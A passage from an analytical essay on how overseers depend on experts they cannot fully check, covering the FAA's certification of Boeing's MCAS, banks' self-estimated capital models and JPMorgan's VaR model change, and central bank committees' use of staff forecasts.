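before the pilot stepped in, and Boeing thought a crew could easily cope with that. With a limit of 0.6 degrees, a single activation would have stopped by itself after about two seconds. After the redesign, one could run for about nine seconds at low speed, so a slow reaction could do much more harm. Boeing's own revised assessment in 2016 classified the event as catastrophic if the pilot took longer than ten seconds. Boeing kept the four-second assumption and did not submit the revised assessment to the FAA.

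MCAS could also activate again after a pilot had corrected it. Boeing reasoned that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would rebalance the aircraft each time. On the Indonesian flight, Lion Air 610, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots were also dealing with other alarms. The same aircraft had experienced the same fault the day before but landed safely after a third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser. So the assumption that a crew could cope was not absurd, but that crew had needed help from someone who was not busy flying the aircraft.

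All of this affected the failure's *hazard rating*, which can be minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Failures with worse ratings must be rarer. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020), Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS below catastrophic, which spared the company a more demanding assessment and allowed the system to depend on one sensor.

The arithmetic behind the "hazardous" rating was generous too. A hazardous failure may have a probability of at most one in ten million. Boeing counted a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range when the system failed, and multiplied the two probabilities:

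10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The system itself could therefore fail with a probability of one in ten thousand and still pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant to help engineers choose flight tests, not to support this kind of calculation.

Some people at Boeing noticed the weak points. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS, and in 2016 a representative raised concerns about repeated activations. The aircraft went into service with both problems, and House investigators found that the 2016 concerns never reached the FAA.

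The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had a wider range than before, but the engineer who reviewed the system safety assessment did not, and recommended that Boeing approve the assessment. Formal risk assessments reached the FAA in November 2016 and January 2017, with certification due in March. The Joint Authorities Technical Review judged that this was much too late for the FAA to influence the design. The agency also received only summaries, while important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files.

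### Lack of skill, lack of information, or overruling

Some evidence suggests that an FAA engineer might have missed the danger for lack of skill. Some of the engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had little experience of key technical aspects of the MAX, and the agency had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines interact. AirInsight, summarising a Senate investigation based on whistleblowers' accounts, reports that the FAA at times lacks the capability to certify complex systems. The agency also used an old rule of thumb about reaction times uncritically, which fits this explanation. But the foreign and American reviewers could not determine how experienced the engineers were, and they believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to a safer design. If they are right, the agency had enough skill to find the problem but did not apply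 it.

The evidence that the FAA lacked information is much better. It includes the two lines among 482 slides, the 2013 minutes, the unsubmitted assessments and the testimony of the engineer who recommended delegation. Most of this concerns MCAS directly, and several separate inquiries agree on it, though they agree less on how far Boeing was at fault. The Department of Transportation Inspector General's 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established process, and that the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS.

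That finding is more worrying than a simple breach of the rules, because it means an applicant that followed them might have left the FAA almost as ignorant. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA relied on Boeing to identify which changes were significant. The FAA could have refused approval until it saw more information, but it mostly didn't ask. European regulators had already recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of single and multiple failures, which Boeing treated as an internal document. Boeing had not updated that analysis for MCAS, so reading it would not have settled the matter, but an engineer might have noticed that MCAS was missing.

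Boeing's managers had a similar problem. According to a heading in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report, the project's chief engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Test pilots, designers and authorised representatives each held part of the company's knowledge, so even a candid manager could not have told the FAA everything Boeing's staff knew.

The least supported explanation for the approval of MCAS is that managers overruled FAA experts. House investigators found FAA managers siding with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts, but the example they named concerns lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. For the MAX, the evidence concerns who controlled delegation. A former FAA engineer told Gates and colleagues that managers had the final say on delegation, and that when time ran short they sometimes signed documents themselves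 or handed the review back to Boeing. If a manager takes a review away before the expert has formed an opinion, the expert loses influence without being overruled, and there would be no record of a disagreement for investigators to find.

Staff surveys suggest that pressure was common at both the FAA and Boeing, though they do not link it to any particular decision. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason employees did not report safety issues. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who answered perceived undue pressure. Boeing's procedures also required these representatives to try to resolve problems within the company before taking them to the FAA. They had the knowledge the FAA needed, but they depended on Boeing for pay and promotion, so they were hardly an independent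 check.

### Taking control back

The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX at any time. It began its first detailed review of MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software with a target date of 12 April. By the time of the second crash, some FAA engineers fully understood the system, but the agency did not ground the aircraft until 13 March, three days after that crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

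During the grounding, the FAA's approval again rested on its own evaluation of the design. FAA (2022) lists the safety issues that the agency examined, including the single sensor, the repeated commands and the software's authority over the stabiliser. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how a separate board of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing evaluated the redesign. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. The agency could understand one aircraft given that much time, but it could not give every system on every new design the same attention.

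Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who will act on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with them. It also bars the agency from delegating findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. These provisions closely match the MCAS failures. Two months after the law passed, the chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) promised to press the FAA to implement them without delay. The official page lists two of the Inspector General's 14 recommendations from that time as still open, including an update of the Changed Product Rule.

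In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew off a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight over Oregon, but nobody died. The bolts that should have held the panel were missing, a manufacturing fault that stricter design review would not have caught. In testimony published by the Department of Transportation, the FAA said it had capped MAX production, sent more inspectors to Boeing's plants and begun to study reforms of delegation.

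One of the powers at stake was the right to issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs before delivery. The FAA had taken this right from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. According to her office, Senator Tammy Duckworth asked Boeing's chief executive four times at a 2025 Senate hearing to promise not to seek or accept such powers until the FAA had repaired its own oversight, which the Inspector General had called "not effective". He made no firm commitment. In September 2025 the FAA returned part of the right, with its own inspectors and Boeing's staff issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This gives the agency a regular sample of finished aircraft to compare with those that Boeing passes, and it keeps the agency's inspectors in practice.

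Boeing's directors also held formal authority over the company's engineers, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to use it. In September 2021, in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a Delaware court let the main claim against them proceed. The law generally protects directors who rely on experts in good faith. But the shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss the subject and had no system for learning of safety problems. The judge had to assume at that stage that these allegations were true, and found that they would support a claim of bad faith. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Under the ruling, directors who do not understand flight-control software must still arrange for someone to tell them when it is dangerous.

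## Bank supervisors and the banks' own risk models

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators set a minimum, and since the mid-2000s international rules have let large banks calculate much of it themselves, using statistical models that their supervisors approve. As with delegated certification at Boeing, the experts work for the regulated company. But a bank supervisor approves a method instead of a finished design. The approved model then produces a figure for every loan, and supervisors never look at most of those figures.

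### Why banks calculate their own requirements

The first international agreement, the Basel Accord of 1988, required banks to hold capital worth 8% of almost any loan to a company, however risky the borrower was. Safe loans earn less interest, so banks had a reason to get rid of them and keep the risky ones. In 2004 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national supervisors and central banks agree on common standards, published Basel II, a revised framework in which the requirement rises with the loan's risk. Somebody then had to estimate that risk, and the banks had the borrowers' accounts, their repayment records and the staff to study them.

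The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes how the work is divided. Every bank that uses the model-based approach estimates the *probability of default* (PD), the average share of borrowers in a given rating grade who will default within a year. In the "advanced" version of the approach, the bank also estimates the *loss given default* (LGD), the share of the outstanding amount that it will fail to recover if a borrower defaults. On a loan of €10 million with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45%, the expected loss is €45,000 a year, which the bank should cover from interest and provisions.

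Capital is meant to cover losses in much worse years. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss that a bank will exceed only with a small, chosen probability. Basel II sets that probability at 0.1% a year, so a bank with accurate estimates would lose more than its capital about once in a thousand years. The Committee chose such a strict level partly to allow for errors in the banks' own estimates. This margin can absorb many honest errors, but a bank that always underestimates its risk will use it up.

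Supervisors and banks both want the bank to know which borrowers are risky, but their interests differ on how much capital it should hold against that risk. Shareholders keep the profits in good years, while creditors, deposit insurers or taxpayers bear part of the loss in a disastrous one, so shareholders tend to prefer less capital than the supervisor does. A bank could therefore profit from using one estimate of risk to set interest rates and giving its supervisor a lower one. Basel II's requirement that banks also use their regulatory ratings in lending decisions is meant to prevent this.

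### What half a percentage point is worth

For a loan to a large company, before an adjustment for the length of the loan, the required capital as a share of the loan is

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

N is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a threshold into a probability, and G is its inverse. R describes how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy. Apart from a term too small to matter here, it is

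R = 0.12 × (1 − w) + 0.24 × w, with w = e^(−50 × PD)

The formula is based on a model in which a company defaults when the value of its assets falls below a threshold. G(PD) is the threshold that matches the bank's estimate of the default probability in normal conditions. The term with G(0.999) adjusts that threshold for a once-in-a-thousand-years downturn, and N converts the result into a default probability for that year. The formula then subtracts the ordinary PD, because interest and provisions should cover ordinary losses, and multiplies the difference by the share of the loan that the bank would lose.

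| Bank's estimate of PD | R | Default probability in the terrible year | Capital required, with LGD at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.193 | 14.0% | 5.86% |
| 0.5% | 0.213 | 9.8% | 4.17% |

So halving the estimate cuts the requirement for a one-year loan by 29%. On €10 billion of such loans, the bank needs €417 million of capital instead of €586 million. If capital costs the bank five percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the lower estimate saves it about €8.5 million a year. For a loan of two and a half years, the maturity adjustment raises the requirement to 7.4% of the loan, or 5.6% with the lower estimate, a saving of about a quarter.

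A supervisor would struggle to notice the difference. Suppose the bank has 500 such borrowers and reports a PD of 0.5% when the truth is 1%. It will average about five defaults a year, while its estimate implies two or three. But if the true PD were 0.5%, the bank would still see five or more defaults in about one year out of nine, even with each default independent of the others. In practice, defaults cluster in recessions, so a bank can plausibly blame a bad year on the economy. The supervisor might need a decade of data to be confident that the estimate was too low, and the bank may have replaced the model by then.

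An error of this size can arise without anyone at the bank lying. The modellers have to choose which years of data to use, how to group borrowers and how to treat rating grades in which hardly anyone has defaulted. Each choice may have several defensible options. If the modellers always pick the one that gives the lowest capital requirement, a supervisor could review each choice separately and find nothing to object to.

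### Loans under two sets of rules in Germany

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, looked for this bias in data on individual German loans. German banks that adopted the new approach moved one portfolio to it at a time, so for several years each had some loans under its own models and others under the traditional rules, where its PD estimates did not affect the requirement. Comparing the two groups within a bank rules out the explanation that banks with models were simply more reckless than banks without them.

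In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues found that the estimates the banks used for regulation were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The worked example uses the lower figure. With the higher figure, a bank might report a PD of 0.5% for borrowers whose true PD was 1.5%, and hold capital of 4.2% where the formula requires 6.9%. Loans that banks made under the models also defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the traditional rules, although the models assigned them lower risk.

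The banks charged higher interest on those same loans. This finding is the hardest to reconcile with an honest mistake, because it suggests that the loan officers knew about a risk missing from the regulatory estimates. In the published version, Behn and colleagues also report that underreporting was greater at banks with more to gain from it, and that large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

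The size of the estimate calls for some caution because the data include the financial crisis and its aftermath. A PD is meant to be an average for normal conditions, so even a model built in good faith would be expected to underpredict defaults somewhat in those years. The comparison with other loans deals with much of this problem but maybe not all of it, since banks had some say in which portfolios they moved first.

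Plosser and Santos avoided the difficulty in another way, using American data on large corporate loans that several banks make jointly. They compared the default probabilities that different banks reported for the same borrower. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities, and because the borrower was the same, the difference has to come from the banks.

The Basel Committee published a more reassuring comparison in 2013. The Committee asked 32 large international banks to assess the same hypothetical loans, and they mostly agreed about which borrowers were riskier, though less about how risky they were. For 22 of the 32, replacing the bank's estimates with the typical ones would have changed a capital ratio of 10% by less than one percentage point. The Committee also attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights to real differences in their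 assets. So the models contained a lot of genuine information. But the comparison was only between banks, so it would not have revealed a problem if they had all lowered their estimates by the same amount.

The German models had all passed a supervisor's review, so approval didn't remove the bias. It may have kept the bias from being larger, since a bank that expects a review will leave out assumptions it could not defend. The choice of reviewer also seems to matter. In a later survey of the research, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) report that banks have less discretion when there is more distance between them and their supervisors.

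### JPMorgan's new model

Banks also use VaR internally to limit how much risk their traders take. In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invests deposits the bank has not lent out, had a large portfolio of credit derivatives. The value of these contracts depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank's VaR was the loss that such a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In January, the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit.

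Management temporarily raised the limit because it expected a new model to produce a lower figure soon, according to JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update*, the bank's own account from later that year. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, authorised the increase in an email that read "I approve", which the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations quoted in its March 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*. At the end of January the bank's Model Review Group, which was independent of the investment office, approved the new model. The office's reported VaR promptly fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced their positions. They kept adding to them until 23 March, when their managers told them to stop.

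The task force's final report, from January 2013, described a poor review of the model. The investment office had pressed for a quick decision, and the reviewers did little testing against past results. They noticed that employees calculated the VaR in spreadsheets, copying and pasting data by hand, and that this was likely to cause errors. They approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it never did. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job, and some of its risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge the traders.

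One of the spreadsheets divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the volatility that went into the model, according to the case-study site Forensic Legibility. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would have given 10/210, or 4.8%. The task force could not establish how much of the fall in VaR came from this mistake. The investment office had expected its new method to lower the figure anyway. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, blamed "sloppy implementation", as IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings* reported.

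The mistake attracted most of the attention, but how the change came about seems to me a more general problem. The office subject to the risk limit developed the new model for measuring its own risk while it was over that limit. Forensic Legibility argues that the review considered whether the method was defensible and gave too little weight to who was proposing it. A reviewer who asked how the new model would affect the breach would have had good reason to slow down, even without understanding any of the mathematics.

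The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Even the higher figure is tiny compared with the loss, because VaR estimates losses on an ordinary bad day, not losses from a huge position that the holder can't sell. An accurate figure would have kept the office over its limit and forced a discussion of why. It might not have done more, since management had already shown it was willing to raise the limit.

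The bank's main supervisor was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury. The Senate investigators found that JPMorgan's routine reports had told the OCC about the breached limits and about a coming model that would lower the VaR, and that the agency did not follow up. Some of the investment office's regular reports then stopped arriving, and the OCC did not ask for them until newspapers had written about the trades in April. The investigators also accused the bank of withholding information and misleading the agency. But JPMorgan had told the OCC about the new model, whereas Boeing had told the FAA little about MCAS, so the OCC could have asked to see the model.

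In January 2013 JPMorgan accepted formal orders from the OCC and the Federal Reserve to correct its failings. The bank said it had already begun to do so. Cavanagh said it had strengthened the Model Review Group and re-examined all its VaR models for market risk.

### Validators with the power to stop a model

In April 2011, nine months before the JPMorgan approval, the Federal Reserve and the OCC described a better kind of review in their guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can identify a model's weaknesses and get them corrected. Under the guidance, effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, their competence and their influence within the bank.

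JPMorgan's reviewers knew enough to see that the spreadsheets were a danger, but they had too little influence, or used too little of it, to delay approval until the office had dealt with them. A reviewer who allows conditions to be met after approval gives up most of the bargaining power that comes with the right to refuse.

The bank still pays its internal validators, so they are not fully independent. Their advantages over an outside supervisor are that they can see the code and data, can rebuild the model to check its answer, and may outnumber the government examiners assigned to the bank by dozens to one. Effective challenge is better suited to catching models that hide large trading losses than models that set capital requirements too low. A bank's owners want to know about a coming loss, but they have much less reason to welcome a finding that the bank should hold more capital.

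On 17 April 2026 the three main US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). They withdrew several related documents the same day, including one from 1997 on credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance keeps the principle of effective independent challenge but lets banks adapt their checks to each model's complexity and importance, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

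The new guidance also creates no enforceable standards, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. That may be a smaller change than it sounds, because the 2011 document was guidance too. More strikingly, the new guidance covers other AI models but not generative or agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore excludes the models that validators would find hardest to analyze.

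### A floor under the result

Regulators can also limit what a bank gains from a low estimate without understanding the bank's model. The simplest way is to restrict the inputs to the capital formula. For most loans, the Basel Committee does not let a bank use a probability of default below 0.05%, however safe the bank believes the borrower to be. This rules out the most extreme estimates but has no effect on a bank that reports 0.5% when the true figure is 1%.

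An *output floor* prevents a bank's models from bringing its total capital requirement below a set percentage of what it would need under standard rules, which use fixed weights for broad categories of loan. Basel II had a temporary floor that fell over three years from 95% to 90% and then 80% of the requirement under the 1988 rules, according to the BIS, the international institution that hosts the Committee. In 2017 the Committee agreed on a permanent floor of 72.5% of the standard requirement.

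In the worked example, the floor removes nearly all the profit from understating a PD. The standard capital requirement for a company without a credit rating is normally 8% of the loan, and the floor is 72.5% of that, or 5.8%. A bank that honestly reports a PD of 1% needs 5.86%. If it reports 0.5% instead, its requirement falls only to 5.8%, when without the floor it would fall to 4.17%. In practice the floor applies to the bank's total and not to each loan, so a bank whose total is well above the floor can still gain by understating some PDs.

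Under the floor, even an honest bank that lends only to very safe companies has to hold 5.8%, so it has less reason to prefer such companies. This was the original complaint about the 1988 rules. Behn, Haselmann and Vig nonetheless concluded from their German results that simpler and more transparent rules would work better than further additions to the models. In their 2025 survey, Behn and colleagues point to the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets without using risk estimates.

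As of 2026, the European Union is phasing in the floor, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030, and Britain has postponed its version until 2027. Large American banks already have to calculate their capital requirements both with models and under standard rules, and meet the higher requirement. In 2023 the US agencies proposed a new system with a 72.5% floor (Simpson Thacher, 2026), but they have since abandoned that plan.

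The agencies' March 2026 proposal would go further than the 2023 one it replaces by removing internal models for credit and operational risk from the capital rules, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). Fox Rothschild still expect most banks to find the package as a whole considerably more favourable. The agencies took comments until 18 June. Under the proposal, a bank could no longer lower its capital requirement by underestimating the chance that a company will default. It could still use its models to decide whom to lend to and at what price, where a wrong estimate costs the bank its own money.

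## Central bank committees and their staff forecasts

The committees that set interest rates rely heavily on forecasts from their own economists, much as the FAA and the surveillance court rely on experts. But the economists' mistakes soon become public, and they earn nothing extra from a high or low interest rate. A central bank can check a one-year inflation forecast after a year, whereas a bank supervisor may need ten years of defaults to find out that a bank's model was too optimistic. Deference has probably done less damage here than in any of the other human cases.

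### What the staff send the committee

The US Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the Federal Reserve's main interest rate. Its voters are the governors in Washington, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four of the other eleven Reserve Bank presidents, who vote in rotation. Before each meeting, Fed economists in Washington send members a short list of policy options and a forecast, for decades called the Greenbook.

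The Fed's staff write their forecast with little or no input from the policymakers, according to *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024). Ben Bernanke, who chaired the FOMC from 2006 to 2014, thinks this is probably because the committee is too large and scattered to take part. The Fed keeps the staff forecast secret for five years, but every quarter it publishes the policymakers' own projections without names.

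The Bank of England's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) works much more closely with its staff. Five members are senior Bank officials, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, appoints the other four from outside the Bank. Five or six weeks before a decision, the staff begin updating their previous forecast with new data. About two weeks later they show the committee a provisional version, which they revise over a series of joint meetings. The committee approves the result in the week before it votes. People at the Bank often call the forecast "MPC-owned but staff-led".

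The members' ownership of the forecast was partly real. By the time of Bernanke's review, they had come to believe that inflation was pushing up wages more strongly, and for longer, than the models implied, and had changed the forecasts for wages and inflation accordingly. But a member who disagreed with the published forecast could not formally dissent from it, and could only explain the disagreement in a speech or before Parliament.

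### Do the committee's own forecasts add anything?

In 2008 Christina and David Romer, economists at Berkeley, tested whether FOMC members knew anything useful that their staff did not. Twice a year the committee published forecasts of inflation and unemployment in a report to Congress. The Romers compared these forecasts, from 1979 onwards, with the staff's forecasts and with what later happened. They estimated the equation

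outcome = a + b × (staff forecast) + c × (committee forecast) + error

If the members add useful information, c should be clearly above zero. The Romers found that b was about one and c about zero, for both inflation and unemployment. So if the staff expected inflation of 3% and the committee expected 3.4%, the best prediction was still about 3%. The staff's forecasts also had smaller squared errors on average. This is a poor result for the committee, because members had the staff forecast when they made their own and could have matched its accuracy by copying it. They presumably also knew more than the staff about what they intended to do with interest rates.

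The Romers also looked at the part of interest rate changes that the staff forecasts could not explain. When the committee expected more inflation than the staff did, it tended to set tighter policy than the staff forecast alone would imply. The Romers concluded that members might be acting on information of little or even negative value. They suggested that the staff present policy options with a forecast for each, and that the committee choose among them without debating the forecasts.

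The Romers complained that the members used their authority badly, and their evidence is fairly damning about the members' forecasting. But it is also good evidence that the authority was real. An outsider who knew both the staff forecast and where the members disagreed with it would have predicted interest rates better than one who knew only the staff forecast. By the test Kokotajlo applied to the king and his vizier, the committee had therefore not handed its decisions to the staff.

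Christina Romer told the Minneapolis Fed that the study was a first pass at the topic with limited data. Its main result has not held up in later data. *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited* (Binder and Wetzel, 2018) found that policymakers improved on the staff forecasts in more recent years, and added more when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. If that is right, the Romers' division of labour would have removed the members' views from the forecast just when those views were most useful.

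### Publishing the worst case

*A defence of the FOMC* (Ellison and Sargent, 2009) argues that the Romers compared two different kinds of forecast. In the paper's account, the staff predict what will probably happen. The committee doubts the staff's model, so it works out how badly things could go if the model is somewhat wrong, sets interest rates to cope with that, and publishes the bad case as its forecast.

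The method imagines a game against an opponent who tampers with the model to hurt the policymaker, but who pays a penalty for tampering. A simplified version with one period and a fixed interest rate shows how it works. Suppose the staff expect inflation to miss its target by g percentage points. The opponent adds v to the miss, to make the loss ½(g + v)² as large as possible, minus a penalty of ½θv². For θ above one, the most damaging choice is v = g/(θ − 1), so the worst case is

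g + v = g × θ/(θ − 1)

With a target of 2% and a staff forecast of 3%, g is 1. If θ is 5, the committee publishes a forecast of 3.25%. If it trusts the model less and θ is 2, it publishes 4%. As θ falls towards 1, the worst case grows without limit and no policy can protect against it, which Ellison and Sargent call "neurotic breakdown".

Their full model adds changing unemployment and two separate penalties, one for doubts about how the economy will develop and one for doubts about its present state. They used it to simulate a committee that publishes worst cases, and ran the Romers' regression on the simulated data. For inflation, the weights were 1.22 on the staff forecast and −0.16 on the committee's. For unemployment, they were 1.02 and −0.15. Both committee weights were within one standard error of zero, so a committee using its staff's work sensibly could have produced the Romers'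 results.

It is much less certain that the real committee did this. Its inflation forecasts were on average 0.13 percentage points above the staff's, which fits a worst case, but its unemployment forecasts were 0.06 points below, which looks optimistic. Ellison and Sargent reply that in their model low unemployment together with high inflation can signal worse trouble later. They match both averages by assuming that the committee hardly doubts the model's description of how the economy moves but does doubt the estimate of where the economy is now. But they had two penalties to adjust and two averages to match, so the fit is weak evidence. They also admit that it is debatable whether people inside the Fed see their work this way.

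The defence is more convincing as a warning about the limits of what the regression can show. A customer who asks a mechanic how bad the brakes could get, and has them replaced early, isn't trying to predict when they will fail.

### What a perfect forecast would leave open

Even a committee that accepted every staff forecast would still have to decide how much unemployment to risk in order to bring inflation down. Ellison and Sargent's policymaker has a loss that includes

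(inflation gap)² + λ × (unemployment gap)²

where λ is the weight on unemployment. Suppose the staff offer two policies. A gentle one leaves inflation one point too high and unemployment where the committee wants it. A tough one brings inflation to target but leaves unemployment 1.5 points too high. The gentle policy costs 1 and the tough one costs 2.25λ, so a member should prefer the tough one only if λ is below about 0.44. Two members could agree on every number in the forecast and still vote differently, and no amount of economic data would tell the staff which of them was right.

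In Britain the Chancellor sets the MPC's main goal, a 2% inflation target, but the committee decides how fast to return to the target after a shock and how much to guard against bad outcomes. Each member has one vote and must defend it before Parliament. Vincent Reinhart, a former senior official at the Fed, said of the FOMC's members that "they can be bad forecasters and good policymakers", provided that their differing views of the outlook inform the decision.

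Value judgments can also enter through the forecast itself. Ellison and Sargent cite Carlos Capistrán, who explained recurring biases in the Greenbook by supposing that the staff minded errors in one direction more than the other. If he was right, committee members who accepted the staff forecast would also have adopted some of the staff's caution without discussing it.

### Dissents, transcripts and other economists

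Dissenting votes are a poor measure of members' influence. A member who votes against the majority has failed to change that decision, and when a chair adjusts a proposal beforehand to win over a doubter, there is no dissent to count. The surveillance court's approval rate similarly left out the applications that the government dropped. Bernanke describes the FOMC as more consensus-oriented than the MPC, where several members may vote publicly against the majority, but this does not establish that British members have more influence than American ones.

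Close votes are more informative. In August 2005 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee cut interest rates by five votes to four, with the Governor, Mervyn King, in the minority. All nine members had worked on the same forecast, so the forecast alone cannot have determined how they voted.

The FOMC's published transcripts also provide some direct evidence. The Romers chose three meetings at which members seemed to justify a policy by disagreeing with the staff. In July 1979 and February 1982 the committee expected much more inflation than the staff did and, in the Romers' view, set an unusually tight policy. In February 1991 it expected much less inflation than the staff did and set an unusually loose policy. Robert Mayo, who ran the Chicago Reserve Bank, called the staff forecast reasonable in 1979 but was more worried about both growth and inflation. In 1991 Edward Boehne of the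 Philadelphia Reserve Bank thought the staff too optimistic and said he would rather risk too much stimulus than too little. Boehne's remark mixes a forecast with a preference about which mistake to make, so it supports Ellison and Sargent about as well as it supports the Romers. The Romers chose the three meetings to illustrate a pattern, so the meetings cannot show how often members changed the outcome.

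Mayo and Boehne had an advantage that most board members lack, because each regional Reserve Bank has its own economists. Its president can therefore arrive with an analysis that the staff in Washington did not write. This comes fairly close to an independent check, although the regional economists use mostly the same official statistics. Bernanke reports that their work influences the policymakers' projections, but that the staff forecast also has a strong influence. The MPC's four outside members have a weaker version of this advantage. Each has two Bank employees as support, and some can also call on researchers at their home institutions.

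### Bernanke's review of the Bank of England

British inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above what the Bank of England had forecast in mid-2021. In July 2023 the Bank's governing body announced that Ben Bernanke would lead an independent review of its forecasting. He and his colleagues conducted about 60 interviews, and he attended the meetings at which the Monetary Policy Committee made its November decision.

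Members praised the staff, and Bernanke agreed, but he thought the most serious problem was their software and models. Some key software was out of date, and economists had to move results from one model to another by hand. The main model, COMPASS, lacked detailed energy and financial sectors, and its forecasts tended to show the economy returning to normal too quickly. It also assumed that people's long-run expectations of inflation stayed at 2%, so on its own it could not show what would happen if the public lost faith in the target. The staff had stopped using it to predict the effects of interest rate changes and relied instead on other models and their own judgment.

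Bernanke also criticised what he called incrementalism. The staff and the committee started each forecast from the last one and added new judgments to the old ones. This is often sensible, but it can hide a broken model. If the model predicts too fast a fall in inflation every quarter and somebody corrects it by hand each time, the published forecast looks reasonable and nobody has much reason to repair the model.

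These faults affected the committee's authority as well as the forecast's accuracy. The staff struggled to produce alternative scenarios quickly, so members spent most of their time on one central forecast. They could question and adjust it, but had less opportunity to compare it with a different account of the economy. The economists who answered a survey had spent an average of about three years in their current role, whereas forecast leaders at the Fed often have decades of experience in their area.

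The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review. In *Managing the present, shaping the future*, her first speech as deputy governor for monetary policy, Lombardelli said that the Bank had made some progress but had a long way to go. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) and the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) show that by 2026 the Bank had followed some of the advice closely and some only in part.

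| Bernanke's advice | What the Bank had done |
|---|---|
| Replace COMPASS or overhaul it thoroughly | Kept it as the central framework, with a better treatment of energy |
| Use and publish alternative scenarios | Made them a regular input and published them where appropriate |
| Drop the "fan charts" that show uncertainty | Kept them for now, but based them only on past errors |
| Examine forecast errors systematically | Published a first evaluation, with the code behind it |

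The Bank also changed what the committee's approval means. The forecast used to represent the MPC's "best collective judgement", but it is now a staff proposal that a majority of members accept as a reasonable baseline. This formally gives the staff more control over the forecast, but it also makes the forecast less important to the decision. A member can accept the baseline and still vote on a different view of the economy, and since November 2025 the minutes have included space for each member to explain that view. Outsiders can therefore see more easily which opinions belong to the members.

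Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist, compared the reforms to a problem with "no clear stopping rule" in *Evolving UK monetary policy in an evolving world*. He may well be right, but this view is convenient for an institution that has to report progress. Aikman and Barwell (2026) report in *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* that other economists who follow the Bank have discussed at length what the review left out.

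### How the forecasts score

The Bank has published forecasts every quarter since 1992, as *Learning from forecast errors* notes, so anyone can compare them with the official figures. In their 2026 evaluation, the Bank's staff examined the forecasts from February 2015 to August 2025. They measured the typical size of the errors by the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. For forecasts of inflation one year ahead, it was 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 and 3.7 in 2022–25.

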